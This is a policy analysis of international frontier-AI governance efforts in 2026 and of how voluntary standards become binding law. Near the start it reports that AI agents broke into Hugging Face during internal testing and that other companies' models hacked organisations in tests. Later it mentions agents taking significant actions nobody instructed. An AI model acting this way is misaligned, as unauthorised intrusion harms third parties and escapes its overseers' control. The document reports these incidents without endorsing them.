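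Eight of the 20 countries are EU members, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Türkiye. No Latin American leader signed. Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing at the launch (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). The Call stayed open to other leaders, and the Dutch government's version listed 21 countries the next day (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

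The leaders were reacting to events of the previous three months. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and Meta had revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders and so the safeguards need international cooperation.

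The Call makes three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region obtain expertise and trusted evaluations. UN members should explore creating an institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

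The wording for companies is strong, but no company signed it. "Mandatory" is also ambiguous, because the signatories do not promise to pass laws requiring testing, and a developer could claim to comply by adopting an internal rule that it can later change. The requests to governments are easier to meet, since a government can "further develop" standards or "explore" an institution for years without producing either.

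AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, criticized the Call as too timid. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that governments were losing control of companies more than of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce European law and existing laws against computer intrusion, and to punish those responsible with prison sentences or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

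His criticism is strongest against the European Commission, which signed a request for tests and incident reports that its own AI Act already lets it demand. It is weaker against Kenya or Singapore. They cannot enforce European law and are unlikely to be able to jail an executive in California, so a common position is a reasonable start for them.

### The Paris Declaration and its uncertain signatories

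France, absent from the Call, held a meeting of its own on Monday 9 November. About 50 people took part, many by video, including leaders of eight other countries, the US treasury secretary and representatives of the UN and the OECD, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). France had sent out notice of the meeting only late in the previous week, Japan's chief cabinet secretary said in Jiji Press's *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け* (2026). The result was the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which the French presidency calls the Paris Call. (It is separate from the summit statement of February 2025.)

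Official lists of the Paris declaration's signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds a tenth company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

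The Canadian list is almost certainly right about which states signed. Japan's government declined to join, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) and Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026). The UK Prime Minister's Office's account of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), mentions an offer of expertise from Britain's AI Security Institute but no signature. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the same six signatories as Canada. The nine states on the Dutch list are the nine whose leaders attended, so a Dutch official may have mistaken the list of attendees for the list of signatories. The declaration remains open, and Canada was still updating its list, so the total may have grown since.

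The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) exists in two versions. The Dutch and Élysée texts list verification among the matters that need immediate results, along with transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian text omits verification, perhaps because it follows an earlier draft. An organisation with a secretariat would normally keep one authentic text and one list of parties. The leaders' offices saved months by working without a secretariat, but nobody is responsible for checking, two months or two years later, whether the signatories kept their word.

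Japan stayed out even though it shares many of the concerns. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the meeting that misuse in cyberattacks and loss of control were new security challenges. But she said there could be various approaches to oversight, which governments should discuss further, and she promoted the Hiroshima Process as a common foundation. The chief cabinet secretary said that Japan was still considering its response and should not prejudge a particular approach. Joining would also have meant accepting a possible rival to the Hiroshima Process on a few days' notice.

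### What the two texts ask for

| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Six states, ten companies and four civil society groups on Canada's list |
| Testing | Companies should make it mandatory before release | Signatories will establish a common framework for evaluation |
| Outside evaluators | "Sufficient access" | Developers support them "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
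| Disclosure | Transparent safety protocols | Developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Shutting models down | Nothing specific | Developers install mechanisms, including for training and internal use |
| Incidents | Governments should share reports of serious ones | Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and explore a mechanism |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Governments offer secure channels |
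| Harm on a large scale | Nothing | Governments "recognize the need" for clear legal responsibility |
| New institution | UN members should explore one | None |

The Paris Declaration is longer and more practical, and companies agreed to it themselves. Its most carefully hedged commitment is that developers will support outside evaluation where appropriate and proportionate, and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI and Anthropic already let some outsiders test their models, so they could argue that they complied on the day they signed. A developer that gives outsiders very little access could argue much the same.

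In another, seemingly much firmer passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. But this covers only standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so it requires nothing in a country without any.

The shutdown commitment is more substantial. Developers promise mechanisms to pause or stop a model's operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. The limit excludes copies that other people run from downloaded weights, which no developer could switch off anyway. Including internal use fills a gap in the Call, which focuses on testing before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an unreleased system in an internal test, so a rule that only required testing before release would not have stopped them.

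The declaration's only clear new duty for governments is to give whistleblowers confidential channels. On incidents, governments only recognise the value of doing better. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository. This could help small countries unless developers treat most findings as "sensitive", a term the declaration does not define.

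Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration too weak. The text sets no shared limit on risk, so no test result would oblige a developer to act. The criticism is fair, because the text promises "rigorous" evaluation.

The companies nevertheless give the Paris Declaration much better coverage than its six states could alone. The United States and China have about nine-tenths of the world's large-scale computing power, so the countries behind the Call have at most about a tenth. By signing up OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft directly, France reached a good part of American frontier development without the American government's signature. In this case a government, rather than a secretariat, acted as the orchestrator. Google, Meta and all Chinese companies remained outside the agreement.

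It is hard to tell whether the governments changed the companies' behaviour. The French presidency presented the declaration as the first to combine company commitments for a coordinated international response, although the text cites the Frontier Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. In the week before the Call, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct and Anthropic announced work on independent evaluation. OpenAI published its own safety proposals the day the Call appeared. The companies may have signed in Paris because the text suited plans they already had.

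### Two coalitions and the American one

The San Francisco Declaration came six days after the Paris meeting. It came out of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025 with a declaration that AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* described as non-binding. The new declaration proposes five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption in key sectors, supply chains, secure hubs, and security and resilience, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). None of the five is dedicated to outside testing of frontier models.

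The three groups of states overlap less than one might expect. The table uses the launch list for the Call and Canada's list for Paris.

| Texts signed | States |
|---|---|
| Call and Paris | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Call and San Francisco | Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Paris and San Francisco | None |
| Call only | Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye |
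| Paris only | France |
| San Francisco only | India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |

The Dutch list gives the same five states as signatories of both safety texts, because none of the three disputed states had signed the Call.

Australia, Singapore and the Emirates asked for independent evaluation in September and backed protecting chip supplies in November, which is evidence against reading the table as a split between a safety camp and an American camp. The texts do not formally conflict. The lists also come from particular meetings and understate wider ties. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by September, including the EU, which joined in June after France had at first objected, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The American official in charge expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the San Francisco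 text the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), citing the Financial Times. If the Netherlands did sign, it became the first state to join all three.

The absence of Japan, South Korea and Britain is more informative, because they have much of the industrial and technical strength that a middle-power coalition would need. In November, all three were listed only under San Francisco. They may value chips and American protection more than a statement without penalties.

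The United States could also make states choose between Pax Silica and other AI initiatives. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. The draft said that states could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send it. The immediate target seems to have been a Chinese-led AI organisation founded in July. Kazakhstan had joined both that organisation and Pax Silica, and its president also signed the Call in September. But the draft did not name China, and Brookings argues that its wording could also apply to a middle-power initiative with no Chinese involvement.

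### The June order and the Evian summit

On 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 summit at Evian, Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the American government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Newsday (2026) reported that the company said the government's concern about a possible security problem did not justify the measure.

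Access had been uneven even before the order. Anthropic had given 12 named partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Most of the named partners were American technology companies and banks. Britain's AI Security Institute had access, the EU was offered it after talks, and most other governments had none. A country that wanted to use such a model to protect its hospitals needed the developer's permission in the spring, and by June it also needed the US government's.

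At Evian, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said it was good that American officials had recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist". He asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He also warned that American companies could lose value if their government abruptly cut off access, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

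The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme as a way round the restrictions. The partners, which could be countries or companies, would use American models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that European access was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected.

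Such a scheme would ease the middle powers' problem but confirm their dependence on the United States, which would decide who was trusted and could presumably change its mind. Governments were seeking an exemption within days of the order, which shows that they had little to threaten with. The order was temporary, but public accounts do not show that foreign protests ended it, and American customers had lost access too.

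The episode also shows that one government can get a leading AI company to withdraw two products within days, against the company's own judgement. Canada could not have done this. An adviser told a meeting in Ottawa that same week that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen" (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*).

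### Market access

Advocates of a coalition say its members could do together what none can do alone, and their best argument is the size of the members' combined market. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. European rules can also spread when other countries copy them. CeSIA suggests that the EU may provide the first binding and widely adopted definitions of terms such as "systemic risk" for frontier AI.

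Regulators' leverage over a developer is limited by what their market is worth to it. In a hypothetical case, a developer earns a profit of 20 units a year from the coalition's customers. If the coalition demands tests that cost 5, the developer will probably do them. If it also demands that the developer hold back the model worldwide until the tests are finished, and the delay costs 30, the developer does better by leaving the market or by releasing the model everywhere else first. Meta made this sort of choice in 2024, when it withheld a model from the EU, citing the EU's unpredictable regulation.

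Testing is a good thing to demand because its findings can apply outside the region that requires it. Companies usually run the same model everywhere, so a dangerous ability found in tests for Europe would also be present in Texas. Warning labels, delays and bans are much easier to confine to one region.

The June order partly weakens the argument, because foreign governments that are pleading for access to a model cannot very credibly threaten to exclude it from their markets. Their own banks and hospitals would suffer most if they did. Chatham House sees more promise in the interests that companies share with their customers in maintaining trust and preventing system-wide disruption. Companies that want long contracts abroad need foreign buyers to believe that service will continue. That may make them allies against a sudden American cut-off, though it gives them no particular reason to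 accept stricter tests.

The EU is the only member of these groups with a large market and the legal power to exclude a frontier model from it. The Commission signed the Call, but Al Bayan noted that no EU official was on the list of participants in Paris. The three EU member states that signed there cannot exclude a model from the single market by themselves.

### Chip supply chains

American AI depends on foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea leads in the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and Japan supplies wafers, materials and production equipment. In theory, these countries could slow the whole industry.

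They would have trouble using this power to obtain better oversight. American rules already reach some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, so the United States can restrict those exports too. Chips already in data centres would keep running, so a developer would feel an embargo only after months or years, whereas the supplier would lose income at once. An embargo would also cut off the processors that the coalition's own members buy. South Korea and Japan have signed neither safety text, but both have signed an American declaration against supply chain disruption and economic coercion.

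Brookings advises middle powers against using these positions to apply any pressure, arguing that this would provoke the confrontation they should avoid. It prefers to treat mutual dependence as a reason for all sides to show restraint. That seems right. The supply chain might deter the United States from cutting off the Netherlands, but nobody would halt lithography exports because OpenAI had given its evaluators too little time.

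### Evaluation skill

Britain's institute tested Mythos Preview in simulated cyberattacks and published its findings in April, when most governments knew the model only from press reports. Being able to run such tests gives a government a voice in decisions because developers benefit from credible outside tests and other governments want the results.

The members of the new coalitions have less leverage than they need. Of the ten members of the institutes' network, five signed the Call at its launch: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Only two of the ten, Canada and France, signed in Paris. Britain, the strongest member outside the United States, signed neither. Because Britain remains willing to share its expertise, its absence would weaken a threat to withhold cooperation more than it weakens technical work.

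Testing institutes also need access to models to make use of their skill. Developers control that access, and an American order barring all foreign nationals could shut out foreign testers unless it exempted them. An institute can publish a damaging finding, which may embarrass a company or alert a regulator, but it cannot compel the company to hand over its next model. Middle powers could increase their leverage most directly by making access for evaluators a condition of large public contracts. A company that refused would lose that contract, and the government would not have to ban anything.

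### Pooled computing

Some researchers think middle powers should build a frontier model themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls the countries that could do so "bridge powers". It argues that countries risk exploitation if they rely on American or Chinese systems and risk falling behind if they avoid them. The bridge powers could pool computers, specialised data and talent, and aim to build reliable systems for industries that won't adopt a model they can't trust.

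A companion article on the OECD's AI blog, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, explains that training a model has a large upfront cost however much the model is used, while the cost of running it grows with use. Countries could therefore share the training and each run the finished model on its own machines, under its own law. Federated learning would let them train together without moving sensitive data across borders. The precedents for such collaboration are Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

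In their proposal, Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes people who have left those countries, as a French researcher who has spent ten years in California would be counted. The plan would depend on persuading many such people to move, probably for less money.

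Computing power is the larger obstacle. The EU has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, a fifteenth of the American share. The blog article assumed that Europe would have five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The European Commission opened the tender only on 30 July 2026, so that date looks very optimistic. Public and private funding for the sites should reach about €30 billion ($35 billion) over several years. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion, 20 times as much, in 2026 alone.

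A coalition could still afford to train a strong model. The blog article puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years. Abecassis and colleagues concede that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. The coalition would also depend mostly on American chips. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it would remain exposed to American export rules.

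Brookings therefore recommends that middle powers set a smaller goal and concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where they have useful data and buyers care about who controls the system. It also recommends that they pool some computing power, stockpile chips, and use openly available models as a fallback. A determined country can still develop notable models of its own. South Korea produced eight in 2025, which on the UN panel's figures is most of the 13 from outside the United States and China.

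None of this would give a coalition direct control over OpenAI or Google. A good model of its own would make the next cut-off less harmful, and a country that fears a cut-off less can regulate more freely. But building one would add a competitor to a race whose speed worries the same governments. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, told the G7 leaders that democracies should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. That is a reasonable goal for an industry, but it would not help get foreign testers into an American laboratory.

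### Whether a coalition would hold

The United States would probably respond to any coalition with real leverage. Brookings lists options including conditions on licences for advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security ties, and trade measures on semiconductors. Washington could exempt Japan or the Netherlands while applying the measures to the other members. A group formed by telephone in a fortnight has no fund to compensate a member that loses access to chips and no staff to coordinate a joint response.

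Sceptics can point to the leaders' own conduct. Carney called on middle powers to work together in a speech at Davos in January, but an adviser at the Ottawa meeting saw little meaningful follow-up by June. At Evian, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, as the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were proposing. He later signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration. These positions are compatible, but they suggest that Canada would join almost any group that invited it.

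Advocates reply that the companies are not united behind their government. One speaker in Ottawa, just back from California, said that people working on frontier models at several laboratories were very worried about the pace of development, did not consider the American government a reliable partner, and wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". The account is second-hand and anonymous, but it gets some support from the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris when their government did not. Employees who want outside tests may help a coalition more than any threat could, because they know which requests a company could meet soon.

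Chatham House makes a narrower case for coordination, based on what has worked in earlier cyber crises. Middle powers could share information on threats, support joint response teams, and host confidential contacts in Switzerland, Singapore or Britain if talks between Washington and Beijing stall. None of these measures requires leverage over a developer. Aligning with one superpower would not replace them, because even a close ally has no guarantee of access to the best models in a crisis, as Britain and other countries learned in June.

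## Whether voluntary standards turn into binding rules

The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration create no legal duties, so much of their value depends on what governments and markets do with them later. A voluntary standard hardens when law, contract or market conditions make it binding. Some soft law has hardened, but much has not, and people draw opposite lessons from this record.

One view is that soft law prepares the way for binding law. Governments try out wording while mistakes do little harm, companies set up the procedures, and a legislature that decides to act can copy an existing text. Early findings from case studies by the Carnegie Endowment (2000), a Washington think tank, fit this view. In those cases, soft law supplemented binding law, and few soft agreements existed entirely on their own.

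Others argue instead that soft law replaces binding law, because a government under pressure to legislate can point to a voluntary code until the pressure fades. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, go further and argue that states sometimes create soft law deliberately to undermine existing binding rules.

If voluntary standards lead to binding law, later statutes would likely reuse their wording and demand at least as much, and the governments that backed the standards would likely be among the first to legislate. If voluntary standards replace binding law, their strongest supporters would likely be opponents of legislation, and bills would likely stall where a voluntary code already exists. A statute passed after a voluntary standard is weak evidence that the standard led to it, since the same scandal may have prompted both.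 Copied wording is better evidence, but it shows only that the standard shaped the law's content, since the legislature might have acted without it.

### The privacy guidelines of 1980

In the 1970s Sweden, West Germany, France and other European countries passed laws on personal data held in computers, some of which let officials block transfers abroad. American officials suspected protectionism, because US companies processed much of the data. In 1978 the OECD convened an expert group under Michael Kirby, an Australian judge, to find common principles. The Secretariat ran the group and prepared its papers with outside consultants. The Council adopted the result in September 1980 as a Recommendation, the same legal form as the later AI text.

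The guidelines contain eight short principles. For example, an organisation should state why it collects personal data, use the data only for that purpose, and let people see and correct what it holds about them. Legislators could copy the principles almost directly. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 cites the OECD Recommendation in its preamble, and New Zealand's act of 1993 cites it in its title. In Canada, business and consumer groups turned the principles into a voluntary national standard in 1996, and Parliament attached the standard to a statute four years later.

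The Secretariat had no part in the pressure to legislate. Australia legislated after a public revolt against a national identity card. Canada legislated after the European Union passed a directive in 1995 restricting transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, which put Canadian companies' European business at risk.

The United States accepted the same guidelines and encouraged companies to endorse them, but passed no general privacy law for the private sector in the next four decades. The guidelines therefore helped lead to legislation in Canada and plausibly helped to replace it in the United States, a difference that their wording cannot explain.

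### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it in 1989 without a treaty, and its 40 recommendations are formally voluntary. Its secretariat works from the OECD's headquarters but does not answer to the OECD.

Officials from other countries evaluate each member, first on whether it has the right laws and then on whether the laws work. Secretariat staff organise the visits, help write the reports and try to keep the evaluations consistent. The members decide the ratings together. Countries with serious gaps go on a public "grey list", and a very few go on a blacklist.

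The penalty comes mainly from banks. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, has to check customers and payments from a listed country more closely. This is expensive, so the bank may drop them without anyone ordering a boycott. In a 2021 study published by the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

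Governments work hard to get off the list. Monaco was still trying in October 2026, when it signed a new Council of Europe protocol on confiscating criminal assets (UA.News, *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol*, 2026). Monaco may have signed for other reasons, since seven other member states signed the same day.

The pressure is much weaker on the United States, the country at the centre of the financial system. In 2016 evaluators rated it non-compliant with the standard on identifying companies' real owners, but FATF did not list it. Congress passed a law in 2021 to close the gap, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the law's reporting requirement.

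### The global minimum tax

In October 2021 more than 130 governments agreed, in talks run by the OECD, that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The agreement was political, not legally binding. OECD tax staff then drafted model rules and a long commentary, worded much like a finished statute, and the members approved them.

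The rules put pressure on countries that stay out. Suppose a French group earns €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5 per cent. Leaving aside deductions for staff and buildings, the group is €10 million short of the 15 per cent minimum. The low-tax country may collect that money itself. If it doesn't, France may, and if France doesn't, other countries where the group operates may divide it among themselves. A tax haven that refuses to take part therefore gives up revenue and still loses its appeal to companies. A 2022 EU directive made the rules binding on member states, and Britain, Japan, South Korea and others passed their own laws.

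The Biden administration had backed the deal, but Congress never adopted it. On 20 January 2025, President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. Republicans in the House of Representatives then proposed an extra tax on investors from countries that used the rules against American companies. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from the cross-border parts of the system, and Congress dropped the tax. The wider group of 147 countries and territories adopted this "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026. OECD staff had drafted the original rules and then had to help write the exemption.

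American companies escaped only the part of the system under which countries such as France or Japan could tax profits that an American group earned elsewhere. Their subsidiaries in Ireland, for example, still owe Ireland's own top-up tax. A standard can evidently survive the loss of American support inside the countries that adopt it, but it is much harder to sustain when it applies to American companies' activity elsewhere.

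Staff supplied precise wording in all three cases, but the pressure to turn it into binding rules came from European limits on data transfers, from banks and from tax collectors. Much of the wording for AI already exists, and so far the pressure to make it binding comes mainly from the EU's market and a few American states.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe tried to go straight to binding rules. Its preparatory committee concluded in December 2020 that a binding instrument would usefully complement the many existing guidelines. Negotiators finished a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in March 2024.

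*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although neither had a vote as a member state. Commission officials deliberately slowed the negotiations until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022, because the AI Act was unfinished and the treaty could not contradict it. The Biden administration had no AI statute to work from and did not want to act before Congress did. Governments kept civil society groups and companies out of the drafting group and classified its papers, so outsiders can't trace what the organisation's staff contributed.

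The hardest argument was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The first drafts covered AI systems whether a public body or a company ran them. The United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only on public use, including by contractors working for public bodies, and Canada, Japan and Britain supported it. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out. A draft of July 2023 dropped the direct regulation of companies, and Hoxtell finds that far fewer company representatives attended the plenary meetings after that. Companies had little left to worry about, since American ones expected no new duties and European ones would have to follow the AI Act in any case.

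Under the final text, each party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also "address" the risks from other private activity, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it will do. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists differing declarations. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine promises other appropriate measures but doesn't name any.

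The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that China could not join without accepting limits on its security services. The EU's governments did not give the Commission a mandate for that, and the treaty exempts national security. Any government can therefore join without applying the treaty to its intelligence agencies' AI.

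The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe, and by October was still the only one of the 21 signatories to have done so. Its ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The EU's 27 member states have not signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

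The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the Council of Europe's AI treaty "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). A government gains a reputation for supporting human rights in AI when it signs, while ratification adds work at home and little further credit. Once in force, the treaty would also create a conference of the parties, which could gradually settle what the vague provisions mean. Council of Europe rules require any non-member that joins to help pay for the monitoring, which gives a cautious finance ministry another reason to wait. Signing still has some legal effect, because under the law of treaties a signatory must not act to defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

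The treaty's reach outside Europe is modest. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists five Latin American countries that took part in the negotiations, and of these only Uruguay has signed. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* compares the prospects for a binding UN treaty on AI with the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which nuclear-armed states refuse to join.

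Even full ratification of the convention would do little to regulate frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention took on no duty aimed at general-purpose models by doing so. A company that voluntarily promises to test such a model therefore commits to more than the treaty requires of it.

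### How the safety framework became law

Published safety frameworks better support the claim that soft law prepares the way for binding law. In these documents, a developer explains which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first versions in 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish one by the Paris summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with a published framework.

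| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | California's SB 53, in force 2026 | New York's RAISE Act, in force 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Companies that signed | Developers of the most capable models that sign | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Much as in California |
| Who sees it | The public | The Commission, and the public in summary where necessary | The public | The public |
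| Who sets the limit on risk | The developer | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | The developer | The developer |
| Duty to hold back a model | Yes, above the developer's own limit | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | Only if the developer's own framework contains one | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | None | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
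| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

The EU's code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it meets the Act's requirements, while one that refuses, as Meta did, has to persuade the Commission some other way. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* describes the company as the first American one to sign. The EU uses the same method for ordinary high-risk systems. In October 2026 it legally recognized a technical standard on quality management, and The Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explains that a provider may ignore the standard but gets a presumption of conformity by following it. Companies that do something else have to show that they comply, which is often enough to make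 them follow the standard.

California's SB 53 made voluntary frameworks mandatory but left out part of what companies had promised. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The state does not decide what level of risk is too high. Because the law makes a company's own framework enforceable, the company's lawyers have a reason to keep it vague. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers replace much of it with text close to California's, which removed that prohibition.

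The fines differ even more than the duties. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, which is near the smallest the American laws cover. It is trivial for the largest developers, and publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably matter more to them.

Still, the legal status of these standards has changed, and companies have adapted. In 2023 OpenAI chose the scope of its policy itself, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* bases its scope on the definitions in the Californian and EU acts, and uses "systemic" risk to cover what both laws describe. The framework applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally.

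The record fits the first claim well on wording and timing but less well on strictness, because only the EU kept a version of the promise to hold a model back. International secretariats played little part. Companies and researchers invented the practice, the British and South Korean governments collected the signatures, and the pressure came from the EU, California and New York.

The US federal government still relies mostly on voluntary measures. On 16 October 2026, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take. A week earlier, the White House had asked, but not required, companies to disclose such incidents immediately.

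Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company will now push for mandatory national safety requirements. Its June blueprint would write California's, New York's and Illinois's laws into federal law, an approach that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes as "reverse federalism". OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress agreed, the voluntary practice would become binding across the country, and no state could demand more. A company that already follows the practice would have good reason to prefer that outcome, though its self-interest doesn't make the outcome bad.

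### A body to set standards, verify and convene

António Guterres supports the Call for Control's idea of an international institution with these three functions. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the text specifies no thresholds and does not create an agency or a system of compulsory testing, so governments would have to negotiate nearly everything.

The General Assembly could set up a small body by majority vote, even if the United States opposed it. What the body's staff could then do depends on what they need from others.

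| Task | What the staff need | Possible without American and Chinese consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Define an incident and a scale of severity | Experts, and governments willing to use the result | Yes |
| Compare published safety frameworks | Public documents | Yes |
| Test models that anyone can download | Computing power and skilled evaluators | Yes |
| Collect incident reports | Reports from governments, victims and whistleblowers | Partly, since a developer can keep its own incidents quiet |
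| Convene states at a threshold | Knowledge that a model has crossed it | Partly, for abilities that outsiders can observe |
| Test closed models before release | Access from the developer, which its government can forbid | No |
| Check models in internal use | Access to logs, staff and premises | No |
| Confirm that nobody is training an undeclared model | Inspection of data centres | No |

A shared severity scale can be useful even if it isn't binding. Guzman and Meyer observe that some agreements need no enforcement because everyone gains by following the same rule, so an obvious common rule is enough. A severity scale is mostly this kind of agreement. If Japan and Germany both use "level 3" for the same sort of event, their officials understand each other, and neither country gains much by using the term differently. A government or company may still play down an event to avoid embarrassment,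 but it then has to misstate the facts, whereas without a shared scale it could choose a convenient definition.

A secretariat can call a meeting simply by sending out invitations, but the timing is a problem. If the threshold for calling one is a score on a public test of a released model, staff can see when a model passes it. But if the threshold is the ability to do most of the work of designing a successor, the first evidence will be inside the company, perhaps months before release, and staff would depend on the developer, its government or a whistleblower to tell them. A meeting called after release would still help with defence, for example by warning hospitals about a new kind of cyberattack, but it would be too late to affect the decision to release.

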